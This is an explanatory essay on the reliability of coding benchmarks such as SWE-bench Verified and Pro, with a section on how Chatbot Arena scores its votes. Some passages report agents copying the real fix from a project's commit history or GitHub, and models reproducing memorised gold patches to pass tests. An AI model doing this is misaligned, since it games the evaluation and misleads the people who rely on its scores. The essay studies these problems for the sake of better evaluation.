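For the original benchmark, Jimenez and colleagues wrote software that filtered 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects down to 2,294 tasks. It kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue, changed test files and had at least one fail-to-pass test. It was also meant to remove tasks whose tests call a function that the gold patch introduced, because nobody could guess the function's name. But it could not check whether an issue gave a programmer enough information to pass the tests.

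Often the issue does not specify the behavior that the hidden test checks. In one task, a user points out that scikit-learn ignores a setting called "copy" and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting will be removed, in the exact words the developers chose while discussing the pull request, so a model that never saw that discussion has almost no chance of passing.

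OpenAI and the benchmark's creators therefore made a smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three of them independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the issue was underspecified and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or if it had another serious problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, with much overlap, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. It acknowledges that such a strict rule probably removed some sound tasks. From the remaining tasks, about 540, it included as many of the longest as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

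GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, resolved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. Some of the increase came from Verified having a larger share of easier tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the reviewers had removed many tasks that were nearly impossible.

Most Verified tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that an experienced developer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. These estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain mention a trial in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks from the under-15-minute group. They also report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and 9% are requests for new features. Requiring a clear issue and fair tests makes the grading more reliable but excludes much of a programmer's work, such as finding out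 what a vague request means.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, introduced a harder set with larger changes. Its gold patches average 107 lines across about four files, and none changes fewer than ten lines. It has 1,865 tasks in three parts:

- 731 public tasks from 11 open-source projects, in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript
- 858 private tasks from 12 other projects, which can later show whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones
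- 276 private tasks from the code of 18 start-up companies

Deng and colleagues chose open-source projects whose licences might deter companies from training on them, and bought access to code from start-ups, to reduce contamination.

SWE-bench Pro also gives the model more information, which changes what the benchmark measures. People rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements. Where the tests expect particular function names, they also described those functions, including their names. One task asks the model to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue. Its requirements include logging a warning and skipping the book if a search returns more than one match.

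GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them, and Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false fails. False fails must explain part of it, but the requirements also make some design decisions for the model, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A score on Pro mostly measures how well a model implements a detailed specification.

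OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 because of contamination and faulty tests, and recommended Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). It withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). By then, the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

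SWE-bench's website also lists two other versions. Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Multimodal has 480 issues that include visual elements such as screenshots, so a model needs to interpret images as well as text.

### The model and its harness

SWE-bench scores depend on the harness as well as the model. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools, retries and limits during a test. A model cannot read 438,000 lines of code at once, and it needs other software to open files or run programs.

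In the first harnesses for SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to choose which files to show the model. In almost half the tasks, the search found none of the files that needed changing. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of tasks this way, against 4.8% when it was given the right files. Later harnesses let the model work as an agent that searches the code, edits it, runs it and tries again. According to OpenAI, GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based harness to 28.3% with an agent harness called CodeR.

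The harness still matters for much stronger models. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, tested several on Pro's public tasks using Terminus-2, a plain harness in which the model can only type commands into a terminal. It also ran OpenAI's models in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, and compared the results with the scores developers had published.

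| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Developer's published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 mini gained 12 points from a change of harness alone, far more than chance would explain on 731 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored six points higher than GPT-5.4 when both used Terminus-2, but four points lower in the developers' published scores. These smaller gaps are less certain, but they show that a company's rank could depend on whose scores a buyer reads.

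A harness also has to prevent the model from looking up the answer. CAIS found that agents with terminal access could find the real fix in the project's version history or download it from GitHub, so CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses.

The harness's spending limit also affects scores. In Deng and colleagues' main results, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% of Pro's public tasks and GPT-5 resolved 41.8%. In a run with a two-dollar cost limit, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 17.6% and GPT-5 resolved 25.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 often ran out of context space or kept reading files without starting on a fix, which may explain why the tight budget hurt it more.

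Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that the choice of harness moves scores on Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. It suggests comparing models in a standard harness and using the leading commercial tools to find out the most that AI can do. SWE-bench's website similarly has a full ranking of Verified scores, which compares complete systems, and a "Bash Only" ranking, which runs every model in the same simple harness. A company choosing a coding tool should look for scores from that tool, because a model's score in a plain harness may be a poor guide to how it performs in the tool.

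Harness effects are not always this large. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench Pro. Each model's pass rate differed by at most eight points, or four tasks, between harnesses, but the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Two systems with the same resolved rate can therefore cost very different amounts to run.

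The number of tasks can also vary. Epoch AI uses only the 484 Verified tasks that work on its computers, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and OpenAI used 477 when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. A model that resolves 400 tasks, all of them among Epoch AI's 484, scores 82.6% there and 80.0% on the full set of 500.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A pass means that a patch makes the fail-to-pass tests pass without breaking the pass-to-pass tests. This is good evidence that the patch deals with the reported problem, at least in the cases the tests cover. But the usual tests do not check whether another programmer could easily read the new code, and tests for one bug will rarely reveal a security hole. Deng and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks use other methods to assess qualities such as security, performance and maintainability.

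For example, the human fix for HuberRegressor used an existing option in the library's input-checking function to convert the data to the right type. Claude 2 wrote its own function instead. Both fixes passed, but a project that accepts many patches like Claude 2's will end up with several pieces of code that do the same job.

In another task, from the Python library Requests, the issue suggested roughly where to make the change. SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained, followed the suggestion and passed. Its patch used a basic Python function instead of the project's own version, which also handled cases the issue did not mention. Jimenez and colleagues call the model lucky and doubt that a human reviewer would have liked the patch.

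For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the twelve projects in Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, and gave their main reason when they would not merge it.

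Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treated this as the highest rate one could expect and divided the models' merge rates by it:

$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{\text{merge rate}}{0.68}$$

So if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted rate is 50%. The adjusted rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' SWE-bench scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewing.

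The size of the gap depends on the 68% figure, which METR treats as exact when calculating its margin of error. That figure comes from only 47 human patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. A rate of 55% would narrow the gap but not close it. The gap also appeared in all three projects when METR analysed them separately.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that didn't follow the project's conventions. But they also rejected patches that broke other code or did not properly fix the issue, and these are false passes even by the benchmark's own standard.

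Higher SWE-bench scores did not always bring a similar rise in acceptable patches. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of tasks with a patch that maintainers would merge barely changed, while many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 61 and 63 passing patches, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse. METR also found that merge rates were improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than SWE-bench scores. This result is weak because the gap shrank and lost statistical significance when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release.

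The models were at an important disadvantage because they had a single attempt, whereas a programmer usually revises a patch after getting a reviewer's comments. METR thinks better prompts and feedback could solve many of the problems, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models also had an advantage, because METR told the maintainers to ignore the lack of new tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply.

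The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR used one harness and 95 of Verified's 500 tasks. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the share of passing patches that maintainers would reject may be quite different for the models of late 2026.

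## How often do SWE-bench's tasks and tests give the wrong verdict?

SWE-bench's tests produce both false fails and false passes. OpenAI looked mainly for false fails by asking engineers to examine tasks that a strong model kept failing. University researchers looked for false passes by running extra tests on patches that had already passed. Each method misses most errors of the other kind, so no single study gives a complete error rate for SWE-bench Verified.

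### Tasks that reject correct patches

Progress on Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

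The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5% of the 138), the tests were too narrow: they required details of the human fix that a correct patch doesn't need. One of these tasks comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user had complained that pyreverse, a Pylint program that draws diagrams of a project's classes, ignored type hints, which are labels showing what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a helper function named get_annotation, and the hidden tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions it. A model could make pyreverse read type hints correctly without a function of that name, but the test file would then crash while loading, before it had tested anything. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out such tasks when they built the benchmark.

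In another 26 tasks (18.8%) the tests were too wide, which means that they checked for behaviour that the issue did not ask for. SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, has a function that solves equations of the form

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

The function looks for numbers *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. A user reported that it misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues with the same function. The task's description includes only the first issue, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

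The last seven tasks (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults. All 82 had passed the strict 2024 review that gave Verified its name. Unlike the 2024 reviewers, the 2026 engineers already knew from o3's failures which tasks were suspicious.

### The ceiling on Verified

If no model could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score on Verified would be

$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 83.6\%$$

The top score of 80.9% was 2.7 points below that, a gap of 13 or 14 tasks. On this reading, the leading models had almost no room left to improve, and most of their remaining failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark.

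Applying the 59.4% to all 500 tasks would greatly overstate the number of faulty ones, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks for being hard. o3 passed the other 362 tasks consistently, so their tests are very unlikely to regularly reject correct patches. But those tests may well accept incorrect patches, since a test that checks too little is easy to pass every time. The 82 tasks found faulty, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are therefore best taken as a minimum.

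A model could score above 83.6%. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. A model that resolves 404 of the 500 tasks scores 80.8%. If it failed all 82 faulty tasks, it solved 404 of the other 418, or 97%. If it passed 31 of the faulty tasks, it solved only 373 of the other 418, or 89%. The same score could therefore come from a model that solves nearly every task with no known fault or from one that fails about one in nine of them.

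### Models that remember the fix

GPT-5.2 solved one of the near-impossible tasks, from the website-building framework Django, by recalling a feature from a later version. The task's tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and it then implemented the parameter. A programmer who knew Django's release notes could have done the same, but a task solved this way no longer tests whether a model can work out a fix from the issue.

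To see how common such memories were, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified. GPT-5 was given the task's description, gold patch and tests, and could adapt its questions over 15 turns. Another model judged how much contamination each answer showed. When the contamination was strong, a further judge checked whether GPT-5 had supplied the details itself.

All three models had memorized at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the code of one gold patch when given part of the issue's title. That part mentioned a missing username, but not the missing password that the code also checked for. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and gold patch from the task's identifier alone, which is hard to explain unless its training data included the task or its pull request.

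The evidence against Claude Opus 4.5 is weaker. The model named the file and function that a fix to Astropy had changed, and it quoted four lines of code with the comment above them. OpenAI presents this as recall of the gold patch, but the patch deleted those lines. They were in Astropy's public code before the fix, so a model could have learned them from an old copy of Astropy. The question also included a description of what the fix did.

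OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model remembered, so the probe doesn't show how many points contamination adds to a score. Some of the prompts were also quite leading (one was framed as a "memory game"), and a model that recalls a patch in response to them may not recall it during an ordinary test. I still expect contamination to inflate scores at least somewhat.

In the Django task, memorization clearly turned a likely failure into a pass. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training.

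The same probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete gold patch. That was one of OpenAI's reasons for recommending Pro in February 2026, but the advantage may not have lasted. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI attached a note about evidence of memorisation to GPT-5.5's Pro score in its April launch post. Anthropic included a similar footnote covering Verified, Pro and Multilingual when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

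SWE-bench Pro's private tasks offer a partial check on whether models are remembering public code, because the code of the 18 start-ups was never public. When Deng and colleagues launched the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the start-up tasks. The difference could be due to memory of public code or to the start-up tasks being harder.

### The audit of Pro

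In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Software first analysed each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. The agents could run the tests and search the project's code, which helped them recognise when nearby code supplied a detail missing from the instructions. This review found 200 broken tasks. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249.

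OpenAI sorted the faults into four types and dropped the words "narrow" and "wide":

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests (formerly "narrow") | The tests demand a particular implementation that the instructions don't specify | False fail |
| Underspecified prompt (formerly "wide" tests) | The tests enforce a requirement that a reader could not reasonably infer | False fail |
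| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | False pass |
| Misleading prompt | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | False fail |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from Open Library in which the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Deng and colleagues had added written requirements to SWE-bench Pro's tasks to prevent correct solutions from failing, but each added requirement can itself contradict a test.

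The audit led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation of Pro. The best public score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, but not all of that rise came from better models. GPT-5 scored the 23.3% at Pro's launch, and it reached 41.8% under the settings Deng and colleagues used for their main results.

A score of 80.3% is higher than the share of tasks that are sound. It corresponds to 587 passes, so even a model that solved every sound task must have passed many broken ones:

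| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Sound tasks | 531 (72.6%) | 482 (65.9%) |
| Score of 80.3% minus share of sound tasks | 7.7 points | 14.4 points |
| Fewest broken tasks the model can have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is weak tests | 30 (4.1%) | 69 (9.4%) |

The simplest explanation is weak tests, which let an incomplete fix through, but too few tasks had them as their main fault to account for every broken task the model passed. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, it must have passed another 26 broken tasks by the first count, or 36 by the second. Some of these may have had weak tests as a secondary fault, because the engineers often gave a task more than one label.

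Other passes probably came from memory or copying. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, removed Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied the real fix from a project's commit history. CAIS had blocked this kind of copying in its own tests, but other testers may not have.

A model can also guess what a hidden test requires. OpenAI accepts that some models might write a function called get_annotation in the Pylint task, and a model that uses a project's conventions will guess such names more often than chance. Guessing names this way is a real programming skill, even if the test wasn't meant to measure it. Finally, some of the "broken" tasks may be sound. The two reviews differ by 49 tasks, so at least one of them is wrong about a fair number.

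### Wrong patches that pass

The first studies of false passes relied on people reading patches, which is slow, but more recent ones run additional tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches that three coding agents had written and that had passed Verified's tests. They first ran every test the projects' developers had written, instead of only those in the files that the pull request changed. Excluding failures that concerned only coding style, 7.8% of the patches failed at least one test. Correcting for this lowered the agents' resolved rates by an average of 4.5 points.

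For their second method, Wang, Pradel and Liu gave a language model both a model's patch and the gold patch, and had it write tests meant to pass on one and fail on the other. They ran each test 20 times on each patch to exclude tests with inconsistent results. They found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches.

One of these patches was for a bug in SymPy's two-dimensional points. With a certain setting off, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the point had none. The gold patch corrected the faulty check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the error but also allowed points that did have imaginary coordinates. The patch passed because SWE-bench's tests didn't include such a point.

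Different behaviour isn't always wrong, because an issue can often have more than one good fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide whether the other 51, about two thirds of the sample, were correct.

By one estimate, 11% of passing patches were wrong, which raised the agents' scores by a little over six points. The estimate includes only patches that were certainly wrong, so the true figure is higher if any of the undecided patches were also wrong.

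Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write extra tests, then checked by hand each case where the gold patch and a model's patch gave different results. They found 26 tasks in Verified with insufficient tests, which they call "narrow", a word OpenAI uses in almost the opposite sense. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the chart library Seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both *x* and *y*. An IBM agent's patch dropped the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths, so it passed the test but failed whenever only one list had missing values.

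Yu and colleagues also found that the grading software misread test logs. When a log entry ran over two lines, the software could record a comment as the name of a test and miss the real test. These errors affected 271 of Verified's 500 tasks, but only 79 patches wrongly passed because of them. After both problems were fixed, the top two agents' scores fell from 55.0% and 54.2% to 53.6% each.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later produced a much larger correction. It used GPT-5 to write tests for code that the existing tests did not reach. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately wrong patches that could still pass, and further tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed on Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

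Stricter tests can also introduce false fails. In one Django task, the new tests rejected 25 patches for not converting a database password to text, which matters only if the password isn't text already. In Yu and colleagues' summary, the issue is a request to reorganise the code and does not mention such passwords, so the new test seems to be one that OpenAI would call too wide. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the gold patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the main results, and also reported results with those tasks left unchanged.

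| Extra tests | Passing patches found wrong | Average fall in resolved rate |
|---|---|---|
| The projects' own full tests (Wang, Pradel and Liu) | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| Full tests plus comparison with the gold patch (Wang, Pradel and Liu) | about 11% (estimate) | about 6 points |
| *UTBoost*'s tests, rerun on 30 agents (Yu and colleagues) | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| *SWE-ABS*, without the 53 doubtful tasks (Yu and colleagues) | 15.2% | 11.2 points |
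| *SWE-ABS*, with those tasks corrected (Yu and colleagues) | 19.8% | 14.6 points |

The 4.5-point figure is the hardest to dispute, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests behind it. The 14.6-point figure depends on tests that GPT-5 wrote and only the researchers vetted. About one in ten passes by agents from 2024 and 2025 was probably wrong.

Harder tasks don't seem to have better tests. On 150 tasks from Pro, the *SWE-ABS* method lowered resolved rates by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified. Yu and colleagues chose only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the drop across all of Pro would be smaller. Still, the result suggests that OpenAI's audit missed many weak tests. Its engineers reviewed only tasks that already looked suspicious, and a task that models pass easily is less likely to look suspicious.

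### Objections, and where Pro stands now

OpenAI sells models that are ranked on these benchmarks, and it stood to gain if Pro fell out of use. In Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a newer benchmark called DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a reposted article on a Chinese news site, relays complaints that OpenAI turned against Pro just after Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 beat GPT-5.5 on it.

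OpenAI has a conflict of interest, but the faults still exist. Anyone can confirm one by comparing the Open Library instructions with the test that contradicts them. Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-bench Pro weeks before OpenAI did, for a separate reason. In its February audit, OpenAI criticised a benchmark it had helped create and cited its own GPT-5.2 as an example of contamination.

Ganhotra's more damaging objection is that OpenAI published its conclusions without saying which tasks it had judged faulty. Outsiders can check the examples but not the totals of 82, 200 and 249. They also can't recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone, which would show how much of the 80.3% came from broken ones. Ganhotra wants every published score to include such audit results.

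Deng and colleagues work at Scale AI, which runs Pro's leaderboard and does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Scale's description of the benchmark may partly answer it, since Deng and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks made their problems too simple by removing ambiguous issues. That is a fair defence of a task in which a model has to study the code to learn a project's conventions, but not of one that asks for one space and tests for two.

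Pro has lost much of its standing since the summer of 2026. In mid-September, the leaderboard of standardised results published by Deng and colleagues' company had no entries for GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5, so any Pro scores for those models came from their developers. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a new coding benchmark and compared its results with those of DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, but not Pro. Cognition sells a coding agent and has its own benchmark to promote, but a year earlier Pro would have been an obvious choice for that comparison.

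## How does Chatbot Arena turn votes into a ranking?

Because visitors judge the answers, Chatbot Arena can cover requests with no single right answer, such as a poem or a holiday plan. Combining many people's votes on many different prompts into one ranking is the hard part. By January 2024, the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. By June 2026, it had over 82 million votes and more than 10 million users a month, according to Arena (2026).

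### What happens to a vote

The visitor who pasted in a biology question can vote on the two answers immediately or keep chatting with both models until one seems better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. After the vote, Arena reveals the models' names and draws a new pair, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

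Since May 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, so some of the votes that count come from people who didn't ask for a comparison. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these battles tend to have longer and harder prompts, with more coding. They also brought two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects when it calculates scores, so that it doesn't count them as model quality.

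Several filters can discard a vote before it reaches the ranking. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes one that limits how often the same prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes. Another uses a language model to flag conversations where the visitor tried to learn which model was answering, for instance by asking "What is your name?" It flags under 4% of votes. If the biology student had asked that question before voting, the vote would not count.

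In September 2025 LMArena added a filter for people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. Chiang and colleagues had earlier tested an early version of this idea, which compares each of a user's votes with previous votes on the same pair of models. Their test included 25 users who had typed things like "hi" a hundred times and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter of two settings, the method caught 13 of the repetitive users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. Many careless voters would get past such a filter, though random votes mostly add noise and pull models' scores closer together.

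### From votes to scores

If *ξ*_A and *ξ*_B are the Bradley-Terry scores of models A and B, the probability that A wins a vote is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

If models A and B have equal scores, the probability that A beats B is one half. The odds that A beats B are *e* raised to the power *ξ*_A − *ξ*_B, so the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C.

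Arena finds the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. In symbols, it maximises

$$\sum_t w_t\,\big[h_t \log p_t + (1-h_t)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

Here *h*ₜ is 1 if the first model won vote *t* and 0 if it lost, *p*ₜ is the formula's probability that it would win, and *w*ₜ is the vote's weight.

If model A wins 57 of 100 votes against model B, the best-fitting probability that A wins is 0.57, and *ξ*_A − *ξ*_B is the natural logarithm of 57/43, or 0.28. If B also wins 57 of 100 votes against C, the two results together imply odds of (57/43)² = 1.76 for A over C, a win rate of 64%, even without any votes between A and C. If A then wins only 60% of its votes against C, no three values of *ξ* can reproduce all three results, so the fit is a compromise among them.

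Arena reports the numbers on a scale that looks like a chess rating:

$$R = 1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\xi, \qquad P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Arena calls the conversion "purely cosmetic", since it leaves every prediction unchanged. A 50-point lead gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.125)) = 1/1.75, or about 57%. Leads that look large in a ranking can be modest in use:

| Lead in Arena score | Expected win rate |
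|---|---|
| 5 points | 50.7% |
| 10 points | 51.4% |
| 50 points | 57.1% |
| 100 points | 64.0% |
| 200 points | 76.0% |
| 400 points | 90.9% |

The formula allows only wins and losses, so Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, which amounts to setting *h*ₜ to 0.5. It treats "both are bad" as a tie too. Suppose A wins 45 votes, B wins 20 and 35 are ties. With half wins, A has 62.5 out of 100 and leads by 89 points. If Arena dropped the ties, A would have 45 out of 65 and lead by 141. The "expected win rate" in the table therefore includes half of the ties, and a model with a rate of 57% can win outright much less often than that.

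A tie is also ambiguous because, as Arena notes, it can mean two strong answers or two weak ones. The ranking therefore can't distinguish a pair of models that both solved a problem from a pair that both failed it.

The weights *w*ₜ correct for uneven sampling. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others, as its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, and retired models stop collecting votes. Arena therefore weights each vote inversely to how often that pairing appears. If A has faced B 9,000 times and C 1,000 times, a vote between A and C gets nine times the weight of a vote between A and B, so B and C influence A's score equally.

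These weights affect the scores because the Bradley-Terry model is only an approximation. If it were exactly true, any mix of opponents would lead to the same scores, given enough votes. Reweighting can also make the scores less precise. LMArena observed wider confidence intervals when it introduced its current scheme in July 2025.

Uneven sampling can reduce the number of votes needed. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty most. In a simulation based on real votes, random pairing needed 54% more votes than the rule did to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a given precision. It needed only 5% more to estimate the scores, so the rule saves few votes for the leaderboard.

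### Confidence intervals and rank spreads

On 22 October 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) tenth, with a score of 1,495.6 based on 20,506 votes. The score's 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance variation in which votes were collected, ran from 1,490.2 to 1,500.9. Such intervals narrow roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so at 1,000 votes, the minimum for listing a public model, the same score would have a margin of about 24 points either way.

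Chiang and colleagues calculate the intervals with a formula that remains valid when the Bradley-Terry model is only approximately right. In that case, the interval describes the best-fitting score for these voters and prompts. More votes of the same kind narrow the interval without making the voters more representative of a hospital's staff or a law firm's clients.

Arena used to give each model the best rank that its interval allowed, so several models could share first place. In November 2025 Arena replaced this with two figures. The raw rank is a model's place when all models are sorted by score, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals permit:

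$$\text{best} = 1 + \#\{\text{models whose lower end is above this model's upper end}\}$$

$$\text{worst} = 1 + \#\{\text{other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end}\}$$

Four invented models show how this works:

| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,510 | 1,504 to 1,516 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1,503 | 1,497 to 1,509 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 1,496 | 1,490 to 1,502 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
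| D | 1,488 | 1,481 to 1,495 | 4 | 3 to 4 |

B could be first, because its interval overlaps A's. C could be second but not first. Arena uses a loose rule for ties, counting two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. A and C count as tied because both spreads include second place, although A's whole interval is above C's. Scores and intervals are therefore better than ranks for judging whether one particular model beats another.

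Because human votes take days to collect, Arena now sometimes publishes a provisional score, called AutoEval, on a new model's first day. Arena trains a separate model on past votes to predict which answer people will prefer, has the new model answer real prompts from the site, and counts the predictor's choices as votes. When Arena tested this on models released after the predictor's training data ended, the resulting ranking had a correlation of over 0.98 with the human one. The predictor picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their scores were over 10 points apart. Leading models are often closer than that, and even human votes can't separate models within 5 points of each other. An AutoEval score is good enough for making a shortlist, but it includes no human judgments of the new model.

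### Preference and correctness

An Arena score reflects what Arena's users prefer on the prompts they submit. It only compares models with each other, so it could stay the same even if voters became equally stricter about all answers and cast more "both are bad" votes.

To check the voters' judgment, Chiang and colleagues sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models, Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Graduate students at Berkeley, serving as experts, judged the same answers without knowing the models' names, checking facts with search engines and spending three to five minutes on each battle. The crowd agreed with individual experts in 73% to 83% of cases, and the two experts agreed with each other in 79% or 90%, depending on GPT-4-Turbo's opponent. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality.

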